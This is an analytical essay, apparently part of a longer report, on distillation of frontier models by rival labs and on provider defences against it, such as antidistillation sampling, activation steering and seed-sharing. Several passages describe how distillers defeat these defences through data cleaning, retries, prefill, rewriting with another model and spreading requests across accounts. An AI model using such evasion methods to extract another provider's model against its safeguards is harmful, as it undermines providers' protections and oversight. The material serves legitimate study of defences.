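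A new model also earns its developer the most while no one else offers a similar one. In the example, the defence extends that period from 6.7 weeks to 12, which is a large part of the model's commercial life if the developer plans to replace it after six months. MiniMax evidently cares about timing too. Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

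The safety benefit of a delay depends on whether others can finish their preparations before a copy of the model arrives. Suppose a model can find security flaws in widely used software, and the owners of that software need ten weeks to fix them. Many of the flaws would still be open if a copy arrived after 6.7 weeks, but they would be fixed if it arrived after 12. The same delay would help much less if the owners needed 30 weeks or didn't use the time.

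A short delay is also worth little when the rival has nearly caught up anyway, when the capability is no longer new, or when the defence drives away more business than it protects. It may be worth little simply because distillation may not transfer very much. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed", because outputs from another model can interact unpredictably with a student's existing training. One reader commented that their post treats distillation as an existential threat to the industry but admits in a single sentence that nobody knows its true impact. Wildeford and Bearman argue that even on conservative estimates, detecting distillers without punishing them encourages more distillation, which supports cheap defences better than expensive ones.

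### Paying for the delay again

The main objection to defences that only buy time is that they take more and more effort to maintain, because distillers improve their methods and each new model needs protecting afresh. OpenAI told Congress that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. Anthropic found that when it banned an account, a new one took its place.

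Better distillation methods can offset a defence by reducing the amount of data a distiller needs, even if the distiller can't evade the defence. If the distiller in the example needs only 5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, collecting them under the first provider's 90 per cent cut takes 8.3 weeks instead of 16.7. Even if the first provider blocked it completely, the distiller could collect all 5 billion from the second in 10 weeks.

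Developers also add defences one model at a time. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops customers from altering parts of the earlier context they send back to a model. Anthropic applies it to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A distiller with an older account could therefore still use those two models without the restriction.

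Supporters can reply that this is true of most security. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that attackers in general "continuously test our safeguards", and promises that the safeguards will keep evolving in response. Wildeford and Bearman compare identity checks on API customers to banks' checks against money laundering. Banks still run those checks even though launderers adapt. A defender can also pass some of the expense to the attacker. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September, so repeated attempts cost the distiller money, though customers flagged by mistake may also have to pay.

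The reply is sound as long as each renewal costs less than the delay is worth. But the comparison with banks is imperfect, because a bank that blocks a fraudulent payment keeps the money, while a developer that delays a copy will usually face it later. The delay is worth renewing only if the developer has built something new to protect in the meantime.

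## The case that stopping distillation would not hold rivals back for long

Some critics doubt that defences would delay rivals for long even if they worked. They argue that Chinese companies use distillation as a shortcut to training data, and that their ability to build models comes from elsewhere. Without the shortcut, these companies would slow down for a while and then produce the data themselves. Some critics go further and argue that losing it would make these companies stronger.

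Nathan Lambert has made the most detailed case. He helped build Olmo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, and says its makers distilled it partly from closed models, so he has an interest in keeping distillation respectable. In his Interconnects article *The distillation panic*, he calls it important for the American lead to stop Chinese companies from using tricks to extract more from APIs than the developers intended. But he objects to the claim that distillation explains Chinese progress, and to laws based on that claim.

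### Turning exchanges into tokens

Anthropic counted exchanges in its February accusations against three Chinese companies, but people who train models count tokens. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax had made about 16.4 million exchanges between them, so

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

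He rounds this to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable, so he accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

The size of the Olmo set is known and the exchange counts come from Anthropic, but Lambert guessed the number of tokens per exchange. If each exchange were one step of a coding task with 1,000 tokens of output, the total would be only 16 billion tokens. The true total could also be higher if Anthropic missed some requests.

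Lambert considers quantity a crude measure because more data from a better teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student. In a July 2026 discussion with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, he said that the best open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model (Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*). Many people, including him, have tried to improve on it with a stronger teacher, without reliable success. He suspects that the students' earlier training left them too close to Alibaba's Qwen models to learn well from other examples. He isn't even sure that unlimited access to Claude's reasoning traces would make an Olmo model smarter.

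This is why Lambert calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem". A company has to find out which teacher suits its student, which prompts to use and when in training to add the responses. A company that can do this research already has much of the skill it needs to build good models. But Lambert's evidence shows that distillation is difficult, not that it brings little benefit. He believes Chinese companies have found methods he would like to know about.

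### Why a student needs its own attempts

Lambert also argues that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. RL tries to raise the average reward a student earns on its own responses. If p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives response y to prompt x, and r(y) is the reward, the basic method changes the student's parameters in the direction

Σ p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log p(y | x), summed over all responses y,

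where ∇ log p(y | x) is the change that makes response y more likely fastest. Because of the factor p(y | x), the trainer can estimate this sum by letting the student answer and averaging over its attempts.

A teacher gives responses with different probabilities, q(y | x). To use its responses in the same sum, the trainer would have to weight each one by p(y | x)/q(y | x). Suppose the student gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability 1 per cent lower than the teacher does. The ratio is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the response contributes almost nothing. Other responses get huge weights, and the estimate becomes too noisy to use. Researchers call training on the student's own attempts "on-policy". Lambert says generating these attempts takes most of the computing in RL, and a distiller can't get them from someone else's model.

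A researcher at the AI company Zyphra makes a similar case in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026). He sees distilled data mainly as a way to get RL started, and points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by RL alone, without any starting examples. The process was less efficient and the model somewhat odd, but it learned to reason. In his experience, the harder problem is building varied practice tasks that a student model can't cheat on. Zyphra distils from other models because it is much cheaper than paying human experts.

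A teacher can still grade the student's attempts during RL. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that this has made distillation more valuable over the past year, because Chinese companies can use leading models as teachers instead of building practice environments from scratch. Lambert replies that the best models are too slow and expensive for this. A large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and he recalls 20 to 40 million for one by Thinking Machines.

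The cost of grading depends on how long the attempts are. At the price Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol model, $5 per million input tokens, having Sol read 20 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $2 million, which a well-funded company could afford. At 200,000 tokens each, it would cost $20 million. Lambert's argument about the number of requests is stronger. Twenty million gradings would exceed all the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three companies, and would be more than 100 times DeepSeek's share.

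DeepSeek may not have needed that many. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that DeepSeek used Claude's grades to start off an internal model or run a small experiment. If it trained its own grader on them, that grader could have scored millions of attempts without querying Claude again. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it did this or how well it worked.

Lambert still thinks distillation can help a company when it enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A set of solutions from those models could help a rival's model start making progress, which he thinks might gain the rival "a few months on a specific domain". Lambert is an experienced practitioner, but he offers no measurement to support this estimate.

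### Companies short of data

Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital thinks Chinese companies distil because they lack good data. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026), published in his newsletter Interconnected, draws on his visits to most of the leading Chinese developers. American developers buy data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay specialists to write out solutions and assess answers. Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told him it had tried local suppliers, but their data was too poor to be worth the time. Lambert heard much the same on his own visits. His *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects, describes researchers building their own training tasks and says some larger companies, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, can have labelling teams.

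Xu thinks the shortage is worst for independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses, such as video apps and phones. A complete stop to distillation would therefore be a "temporary setback" for the independents and a smaller problem for the rest. As evidence, he noted that Anthropic had accused only independents of distillation.

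That evidence soon weakened. About a week after Xu's post, Reuters reported a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. The campaign targeted software engineering and long agentic tasks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, dismissed the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies, including Xiaomi, of distillation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

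Xu accepted that large companies might distil too, and his main claim was that they depend on it less. That may be true, but if Anthropic is right, Alibaba's own data didn't cover everything the company wanted. Shopping records and videos contain few worked solutions to long programming tasks.

How long the setback would last depends on how quickly China could build a data industry. Xu expects one to appear once there is demand, because the business needs little capital or technology. Three months after his visit, Lambert was already hearing about new Chinese data companies, though Brand warned against relying too heavily on what developers had told them. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* gives a reason for doubt. Several Chinese cities have set up exchanges for trading data, but most see little trade, and companies hold back their valuable data for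 fear of regulation or theft. None of these sources estimates the length of the setback in months.

### Could a ban backfire?

Xu also suggests that cutting companies off from distillation could help them. As Lambert relays the argument in Interconnects, companies that rely on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Removing this "crutch" would give America a short-term advantage but might make its rivals more competitive in the long run. Xu wrote in June that allowing some distillation might be the better way to keep a competitor behind.

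The argument is that a company has little reason to pay experts or build practice tasks while a teacher model's responses are cheap. A ban would force it to do both, giving it a source of data that no American company could cut off.

The ban backfires only if the rival later gains more than it first lost. Suppose a ban sets a rival back by four months, and the rival then progresses 10 per cent faster than it otherwise would have. It would need 40 months to make up the loss, or eight months if it progressed 50 per cent faster. The argument depends on the size of the setback and of the later speed-up, and neither Xu nor Lambert estimates them.

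The argument also conflicts with Lambert's own account of Chinese companies, which he says already have excellent RL systems and solve many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot claims that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. Distillation evidently hasn't stopped Moonshot from learning. If other companies rely on distillation so heavily that they learn little else, a ban would hurt them a great deal before it helped them.

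Allowing distillation would not necessarily keep rivals behind either. Xu says a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. Lambert disagrees, citing an earlier Claude Sonnet that outperformed its teacher, Opus.

### The comparison with chips

Lambert compares the dispute to the one over advanced semiconductors. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips and the tools for making them out of China. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but pushed China towards self-reliance. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers were getting more out of limited computing power while the country tried to localise nearly every major part of chip production.

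China has tried to become self-sufficient in AI chips, so far with limited success. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the controls left China a marginal producer of AI chips. Most of the fast memory for Huawei's AI processors still came from abroad, some of it smuggled. Huawei's founder told President Xi Jinping that he aimed for more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. There are signs of progress. Brand says the makers of the LongCat model trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

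Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that pressure can force progress but that this "is not automatic". In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), she expects costs to rise first, substitutes to come later, and a leap in capability to follow only after a long process, if at all. She says poor substitutes could "entrench the technology gap".

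Xu says building a data industry is far easier than building the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If so, rivals should be able to replace the data they lose to a distillation ban sooner than the chips they lose to controls.

But restrictions on distillation and chip sales also reinforce each other. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more computing power, since a company that can't buy enough chips can pay for the output of someone else's. He adds that accessing a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Blocking distillation would therefore close one way around the chip controls, though Lambert concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more impact than blocking distillation.

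### How much the shortcut is worth

Distillation can work well with a small amount of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8 per cent. The table compares this amount of data with the others, using Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange with Claude.

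| Data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Examples used to distil R1 | 4 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 164 to 410 billion |

By Lambert's own conversion, DeepSeek's exchanges came close to the amount of data used to distill R1 into its student models, though he dismissed them as too few to matter much. The R1 examples were probably better training data, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and could record its full reasoning. The students were also much weaker than today's leading models. Even so, we can't conclude from the number of exchanges that their effect was negligible.

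This reply also creates a problem for defenders, because if 4 billion tokens are enough, a defence that cuts 400 billion by 99 per cent still lets enough through.

Distilled examples can also greatly reduce the computing power that later RL needs. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 16 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent, so RL usually has nothing to reinforce. If a few teacher examples raise its success rate to 5 per cent, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. Without the examples, the student would need about 820 attempts for the same chance. The Zyphra researcher is right that a company can start without a teacher, but doing so takes more computing power, which Chinese companies lack.

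Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It "weakly" guesses that distillation narrows such a gap several-fold but doesn't close it. It bases this guess on a handful of cases that measure different things, such as training tokens saved and model size.

Opinions also differ on how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Lambert takes the model's quality as a sign that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* takes a middle view, that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but was far from the whole explanation. That post names Claude Fable as the likely main teacher, while Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have any effect. K3's quality alone can't show how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot could have reached the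 same quality with more distillation or less.

Distillation can matter in competition even if it adds little to a model's total ability. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written for the investment firm Sequoia, Meyer and Buhler argue that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a leading one. If, for example, a leader scores 75 on a test and a rival scores 70, with 3 of the rival's points due to distillation, those points are only about 4 per cent of the rival's score, but without them the gap would grow from 5 points to 8.

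Supporters of delay can also accept much of what Xu and Lambert predict, since they hope to set rivals back temporarily or gain a few months in one field. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises a policy paper that anticipates transformative AI and a "critical window" for action before it arrives. Someone who expects that window to close within a few years has little reason to worry about Chinese companies becoming more self-reliant over a decade, but Xu's warning matters more to those who expect a longer contest.

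## Can answers be altered so that they serve customers but not students?

How quickly a rival would recover from losing distillation matters only if a defence can prevent distillation. The most direct way to try is to alter the teacher's responses, which researchers call output perturbation.

Defenders look for versions of a correct solution that help a reader but make poor training material. This method relies on real student models learning imperfectly, as the total-variation argument showed.

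### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, search one token at a time for answers that serve customers but not students. They estimate how much training on each candidate token would harm a student model's performance, and they make the harmful tokens more likely.

A provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in, a small model called the proxy. Write θ for the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) for its loss on a benchmark, such as a set of solved maths problems. A higher loss means a worse model. Suppose the teacher has written the text x so far and v is a candidate for the next token. If the proxy trained on v for one small step of size η, its parameters would become

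θ⁺ = θ + η · ∇ log p(v | x; θ)

and the damage to the proxy would be

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ).

Computing this directly would take a separate training step and a separate run of the benchmark for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the response. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a mathematical shortcut. For a very small step, Δ(v)/η equals the dot product of two gradients:

∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ log p(v | x; θ).

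A dot product is the same in either order. The number that gives the damage from training on v therefore also gives how fast v becomes more likely when the proxy's parameters move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction that makes the proxy worse fastest. The provider can compute g once and store a second copy of the proxy that it has moved slightly in that direction. It then estimates the damage from

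Δ̂(v) = [log p(v | x; θ + εg) − log p(v | x; θ)] / ε,

where ε is a small number (0.0001 in their experiments). A token gets a high score if the spoiled copy finds it more likely than the original proxy does, because learning to write that token would make a student more like the spoiled copy. Each of the two proxies processes the text once per position, and this gives a score for the whole vocabulary.

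The teacher then draws its next token with

probability of v ∝ exp( log p(v | x; teacher)/τ + λ · Δ̂(v) ),

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. According to the proxies, only the last token would harm a student, so λ · Δ̂ is 2 for that token and 0 for the others. Its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.37, and after rescaling the three probabilities are 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28. If the provider doubles λ, they become 0.19, 0.07 and 0.74. The teacher now usually writes a token that originally had a 5% chance, and the rest of the response must continue from it. Strengthening the defence therefore also makes the teacher less accurate.

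Savani and colleagues measured this trade-off with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the temperature, which also makes responses noisier. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its score before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent, whereas the teacher still got 70 per cent right with antidistillation sampling. The proxy and the student came from different companies, so the method harmed a model that the provider had not planned for, at least in this case.

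### What the customer receives

A teacher that scores 70 per cent may serve its customers worse than the score suggests. In one example from Savani and colleagues, a customer asks how much a painter earned this month. The response begins with the word "fiber" repeated several times and says that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other. It then solves the problem correctly. In another example, from a setting where the teacher scored 28 per cent, much of the reasoning is nonsense in a mixture of English and Chinese, but the final answer is also correct.

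*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls it "anti-distillation hacking" when a method keeps its accuracy score while the visible reasoning gets worse. A customer who only wants a number may not mind, but someone checking homework or an engineer reviewing a calculation needs to follow the steps.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried the method on a different teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, at the setting they judged most favourable. About 10 per cent of the responses contained repetition loops and 19 per cent had no final answer. Running the proxies also slowed generation by about a third, from 21.5 to 14.6 tokens per second, and the method didn't work with vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models quickly.

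### A better-prepared distiller

Savani and colleagues assumed a distiller that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Libon and colleagues kept the same teacher, proxy, student and training problems and changed only the distiller. They described a distiller by its query budget (how many API calls it can make), its data budget (how many distinct prompts it can use) and its interface profile (what the API lets it send and what the API returns). They focused on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

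In the original test, the stronger of these settings left the student worse than it was before distillation. But much of the damage came from repetition in the training data, such as the same few letters on dozens of consecutive lines. Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitions with simple rules before training, which took no extra API calls and no knowledge of the defence. The student then scored higher than it had before distillation at every setting in the range.

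They also cleaned the data in other ways. When a small OpenAI model marked nonsense tokens for deletion, the student's losses shrank to roughly the size of the teacher's. Discarding responses with wrong answers helped only slightly.

More API calls helped the distiller further. It had 5,231 prompts and could retry each one up to twice if the answer was wrong. With about 10,500 calls, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest of the five settings. The same defence could appear to remove 40 per cent of a student's accuracy or only a few per cent, depending on how many calls the evaluator allowed.

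Libon and colleagues suggest basing the number of calls a distiller is allowed on how much the defence harms honest customers. If the defence makes the teacher wrong more often, customers who need a correct answer will also ask again. When each attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a customer needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts, and more if some problems are especially hard. The provider can hardly forbid distillers to retry when it expects customers to do so. With this allowance, the student recovered almost completely at the defence's stronger settings, where customers have to retry most.

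Prefill, a feature of some APIs that lets customers write the beginning of the model's response, also weakened the defence. Libon and colleagues started every response with the word "First", which raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points. With enough calls, the student recovered almost fully across the whole range. Antidistillation sampling replaces the teacher's top token most often when several candidates have similar probabilities. An ordinary opening word makes the rest of the response more predictable, so the defence changes fewer tokens.

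Providers can close this route by removing prefill, as Anthropic did in Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. DeepSeek's API still offers it. But clean-up and repeated requests don't depend on prefill.

The defence worked better at settings beyond this range. At the strongest setting, extra calls made almost no difference to the student. But at one setting outside the range, the teacher left a third of the problems unsolved after 16 attempts at each, and few customers would pay for such a model.

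Providers already use some forms of output perturbation. According to Libon and colleagues, a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that Anthropic's API secretly added fake tool definitions to some sessions. They worry that a company could rely on a defence that works only against distillers less careful than the ones it faces. Except in a few recent papers, researchers have mostly tested such defences against a distiller who asks each question once and doesn't clean the data.

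### Paraphrases, wrong answers and missing steps

Jiang's *DistillGuard* (March 2026) also assumes this simple distiller, but most of the defences it tests fail even against that. After the teacher has finished writing, the provider can paraphrase the response with a second model, replace some responses with plausible wrong ones, strip out the reasoning, or cut every response off after a fixed number of tokens. Jiang tested nine versions of these methods.

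The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general requests. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored responses, trained a separate student on each altered set, and tested each student on competition mathematics (MATH-500), Python programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench). The table's last column shows how much each defence reduced the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three benchmarks.

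| Defence | Student's maths (%) | Student's coding (%) | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Average loss to customers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| 5% wrong responses | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7 |
| 15% wrong responses | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2 |
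| 30% wrong responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |

Paraphrasing barely hurt the student, and the heaviest version gave the best maths score in the table. Many of these differences are probably due to chance. With 500 maths problems, a score near 67 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, and a 2.4-point difference on the coding test is only four problems. Paraphrasing did harm customers, because it sometimes broke working code and cut the teacher's coding score by 9 to 12 per cent.

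Wrong responses also hurt customers more than the student. When Jiang replaced 30 per cent of the responses with wrong ones, the teacher's maths score fell by nearly a quarter but the student's fell by only 1.2 points. A customer who gets a wrong answer has no other answer to rely on, while the student can still learn from the other 70 per cent.

Removing the reasoning was the exception, but only in maths, where the student scored 31.4 per cent. Jiang describes this as well below what the student could do before distillation.

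But this defence also cut the teacher's maths score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. The teacher had already solved the problems when Jiang removed the working, so its final answers should have stayed correct. The removal step may have deleted or garbled many of them, or the grading software may have failed to recognise answers without working. If the answers were damaged, the student trained on bad data, and this caused part of the drop in its score. The experiment may therefore overstate both how well a careful version of this defence would prevent distillation and how much it would harm customers.

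The evidence that the other defences failed is also incomplete. Jiang compares each student with one trained on normal responses, but the results table omits the student's score before distillation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a capable model. If it gained little from the teacher even without a defence, a defence could remove only that small gain, and all the scores would look alike.

Jiang acknowledges other limits. The teacher and student came from the same model family, which may make distillation easier than it would be between, say, a GPT teacher and a Llama student. The judge for the conversation test was the same model as the student before training, which may inflate those scores. The distiller was also the simplest possible. This strengthens the negative results, since a defence that fails against a simple distiller won't stop a more careful one, but it weakens the evidence for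 the one success. Jiang suggests that a distiller could use the correct final answers to train the student to produce its own reasoning.

### Corrupting the style

Paraphrasing changes the words of a solution but keeps its structure. Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the structure too. They build on earlier research that found small models gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating the style of their teacher's reasoning. If so, training on badly styled reasoning should produce a worse student even when the answers are right.

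The altered answers are written in four styles. "Scratchpad" answers read like informal thinking aloud, "jargon" answers use dense technical vocabulary, "distractor" answers discuss an unrelated subject before returning to the question, and "dead-end" answers start with a wrong approach and then correct it.

Telling the teacher to write this way would be simple, but a distiller could add an instruction to write plainly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay instead alter the teacher's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. For each style they collect 200 pairs of responses, one plain and one styled, to the same problems. At a chosen layer, they average the activations over each response and compute

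v = average of (styled activations − plain activations).

While the teacher writes, they push each activation x in that direction:

new x = x + α · ‖x‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖x‖ is the size of x, so α sets the size of the push as a share of the activation's size. In the tests, α ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. An instruction to use plain everyday English overrode a written request for jargon, but it did not override the effect of altering the activations. A secret key picks one of the four styles for each request, so a distiller can't learn to recognise a single pattern.

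Computing all the vectors took less than five minutes. Generating 20 responses took 236 seconds instead of 200, while antidistillation sampling took 719 seconds for the same 20.

The effect on students was modest. On GSM8K, three of the four students scored 9 to 11 per cent lower than students trained on normal responses. On competition mathematics, two of those three lost 10 to 12 per cent and the other lost 5.7 per cent. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7 per cent on both. A single style could do more harm than this. "Distractor" alone cut one small student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32 per cent, while the teacher scored higher with it than with any other style. The method had much less effect on multiple-choice questions.

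As with *DistillGuard*, these losses are measured against normal distillation, so a student that learns 10 per cent less than usual may still have learned a lot.

The teacher's responses also still contain errors. When asked how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, the teacher rounds 50/60 to 0.83 and answers $9.96 instead of $10. Ngo and Chattopadhyay therefore apply the styles only to users whom a separate detector has flagged as distillers. They assume that such a detector exists and don't test one.

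The method depends heavily on this assumption. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered only half of the responses, the students scored about as well as with no defence, and the damage became pronounced only at 75 per cent. A detector therefore has to catch most of a distiller's requests before the method helps. A provider with such a detector could simply refuse those requests. They reply that a refusal warns the distiller, who opens new accounts, while a distiller who suspects nothing keeps paying for bad data.

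A distiller who looks at the data can undo the damage by having another model rewrite the responses. An older paraphrasing program failed at this, but the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct succeeded with a short instruction to remove irrelevant passages and write plainly. The instruction didn't have to specify which styles the teacher had used. Rewriting made the "distractor", "dead-end" and "jargon" responses easier to learn from, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest that these long responses gave the rewriting model more detail to work with. The defence then only adds the cost of running the rewriting model.

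### Giving many accounts the same responses

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes the random draws that turn the teacher's probabilities into text, but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A computer draws random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If two customers send the same prompt and the server uses the same seed, they get the same response. Normally every request gets a fresh seed. Under lossless sampling, the server first sorts the prompt into one of many buckets, each containing prompts with similar meanings. It counts how often this account has used the bucket, including the current request, and then computes

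seed = F(bucket, count),

where F is a secret function that never gives the same seed for two different inputs.

If an honest user asks for ten solutions to a problem from one account, the requests are counted from 1 to 10, which gives ten different seeds and ten independent solutions. Each solution is as likely as it would be without the defence. If a distiller sends the same problem once from each of ten new accounts, the count is 1 every time, so the distiller receives ten copies of one solution. If the ten prompts are similar but not identical, the responses should be similar too.

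The mathematics concerns the gap between a student's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. If a distiller has K accounts that each make T requests, and the responses are independent, a standard upper bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defence, where the prompt plays no role, all accounts receive the same T responses, and the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. A distiller with 100 accounts and 1,000 requests per account then has 100,000 responses but only 1,000 different ones, and the bound is ten times as large as it would be with independent responses. Diao and colleagues argue that such bounds are accurate up to a constant factor, so the gap itself is larger too.

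When prompts vary, the main term becomes 1/√(NT), where N is the number of buckets that the distiller's prompts fall into. The theory therefore predicts much protection only if N is far smaller than K. Diao and colleagues used 7,500 buckets for each of their two maths datasets. If the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic traced to three companies all worked on mathematics spread over that many buckets, the main term would grow by a factor of √(24,000/7,500), or about 1.8. A distiller who wants a broad range of skills would use more buckets, so the term would grow even less.

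The theorem also assumes that, with the same seed, a small change in the prompt changes the response only slightly. This is doubtful for text, where one different word near the start can lead to a different solution.

In the language experiments, a large Qwen model answered ten versions of each problem. Responses in the same bucket shared a seed with probability 0.7, to allow for sorting errors.

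| Test and student | Before distillation (%) | Normal responses (%) | Lossless sampling (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

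The defence reduced the students' gains from distillation by between a fifth and almost half. For GSM8K, the paper's text reports smaller gains under the defence (11.2 and 35.1 points) than its table does (19.1 and 36.4). On either set of figures, every student performed much better after distillation than before.

In an experiment with image models, the defence depended heavily on the server recognising similar prompts. Diao and colleagues spread a million requests over 50 accounts and scored the student's pictures by a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better. Without the defence, the student scored 8.5. When the server sorted 70 per cent of the prompts correctly and took 70 per cent of the randomness from the shared seed, the score rose only slightly, to 9.2. It rose to 21.1 when both figures were 90 per cent, and to 29.8 when both were 100 per cent.

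Lossless sampling avoids the dual-use argument only because that argument assumes an unlimited supply of responses. As claimed, it doesn't lower the quality of any response for an honest user with one account, because e in the earlier derivation is zero. A student that learned the responses' probabilities perfectly would therefore be as good as the teacher, but the defence gives a distiller with many accounts fewer different responses to learn from. This makes it closer to a limit on requests than to output perturbation, so standards (b) and (c) fit it better than (a).

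Distillers can also work around the defence. Diao and colleagues concede that a distiller could keep similar prompts in a single account, or reword them so that they fall into different buckets. They expect the buckets to be hard to reverse-engineer, but a distiller may not need to know them exactly. If it gave algebra to one account and geometry to another, most of its responses would again be independent, though concentrating similar requests in each account may make the accounts easier to detect. A distiller that wants only one good solution to each problem would lose less, since the defence mainly removes variety among repeated solutions.

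Some honest customers also have several accounts. Researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less variety than the model produces, and Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer them separate access.

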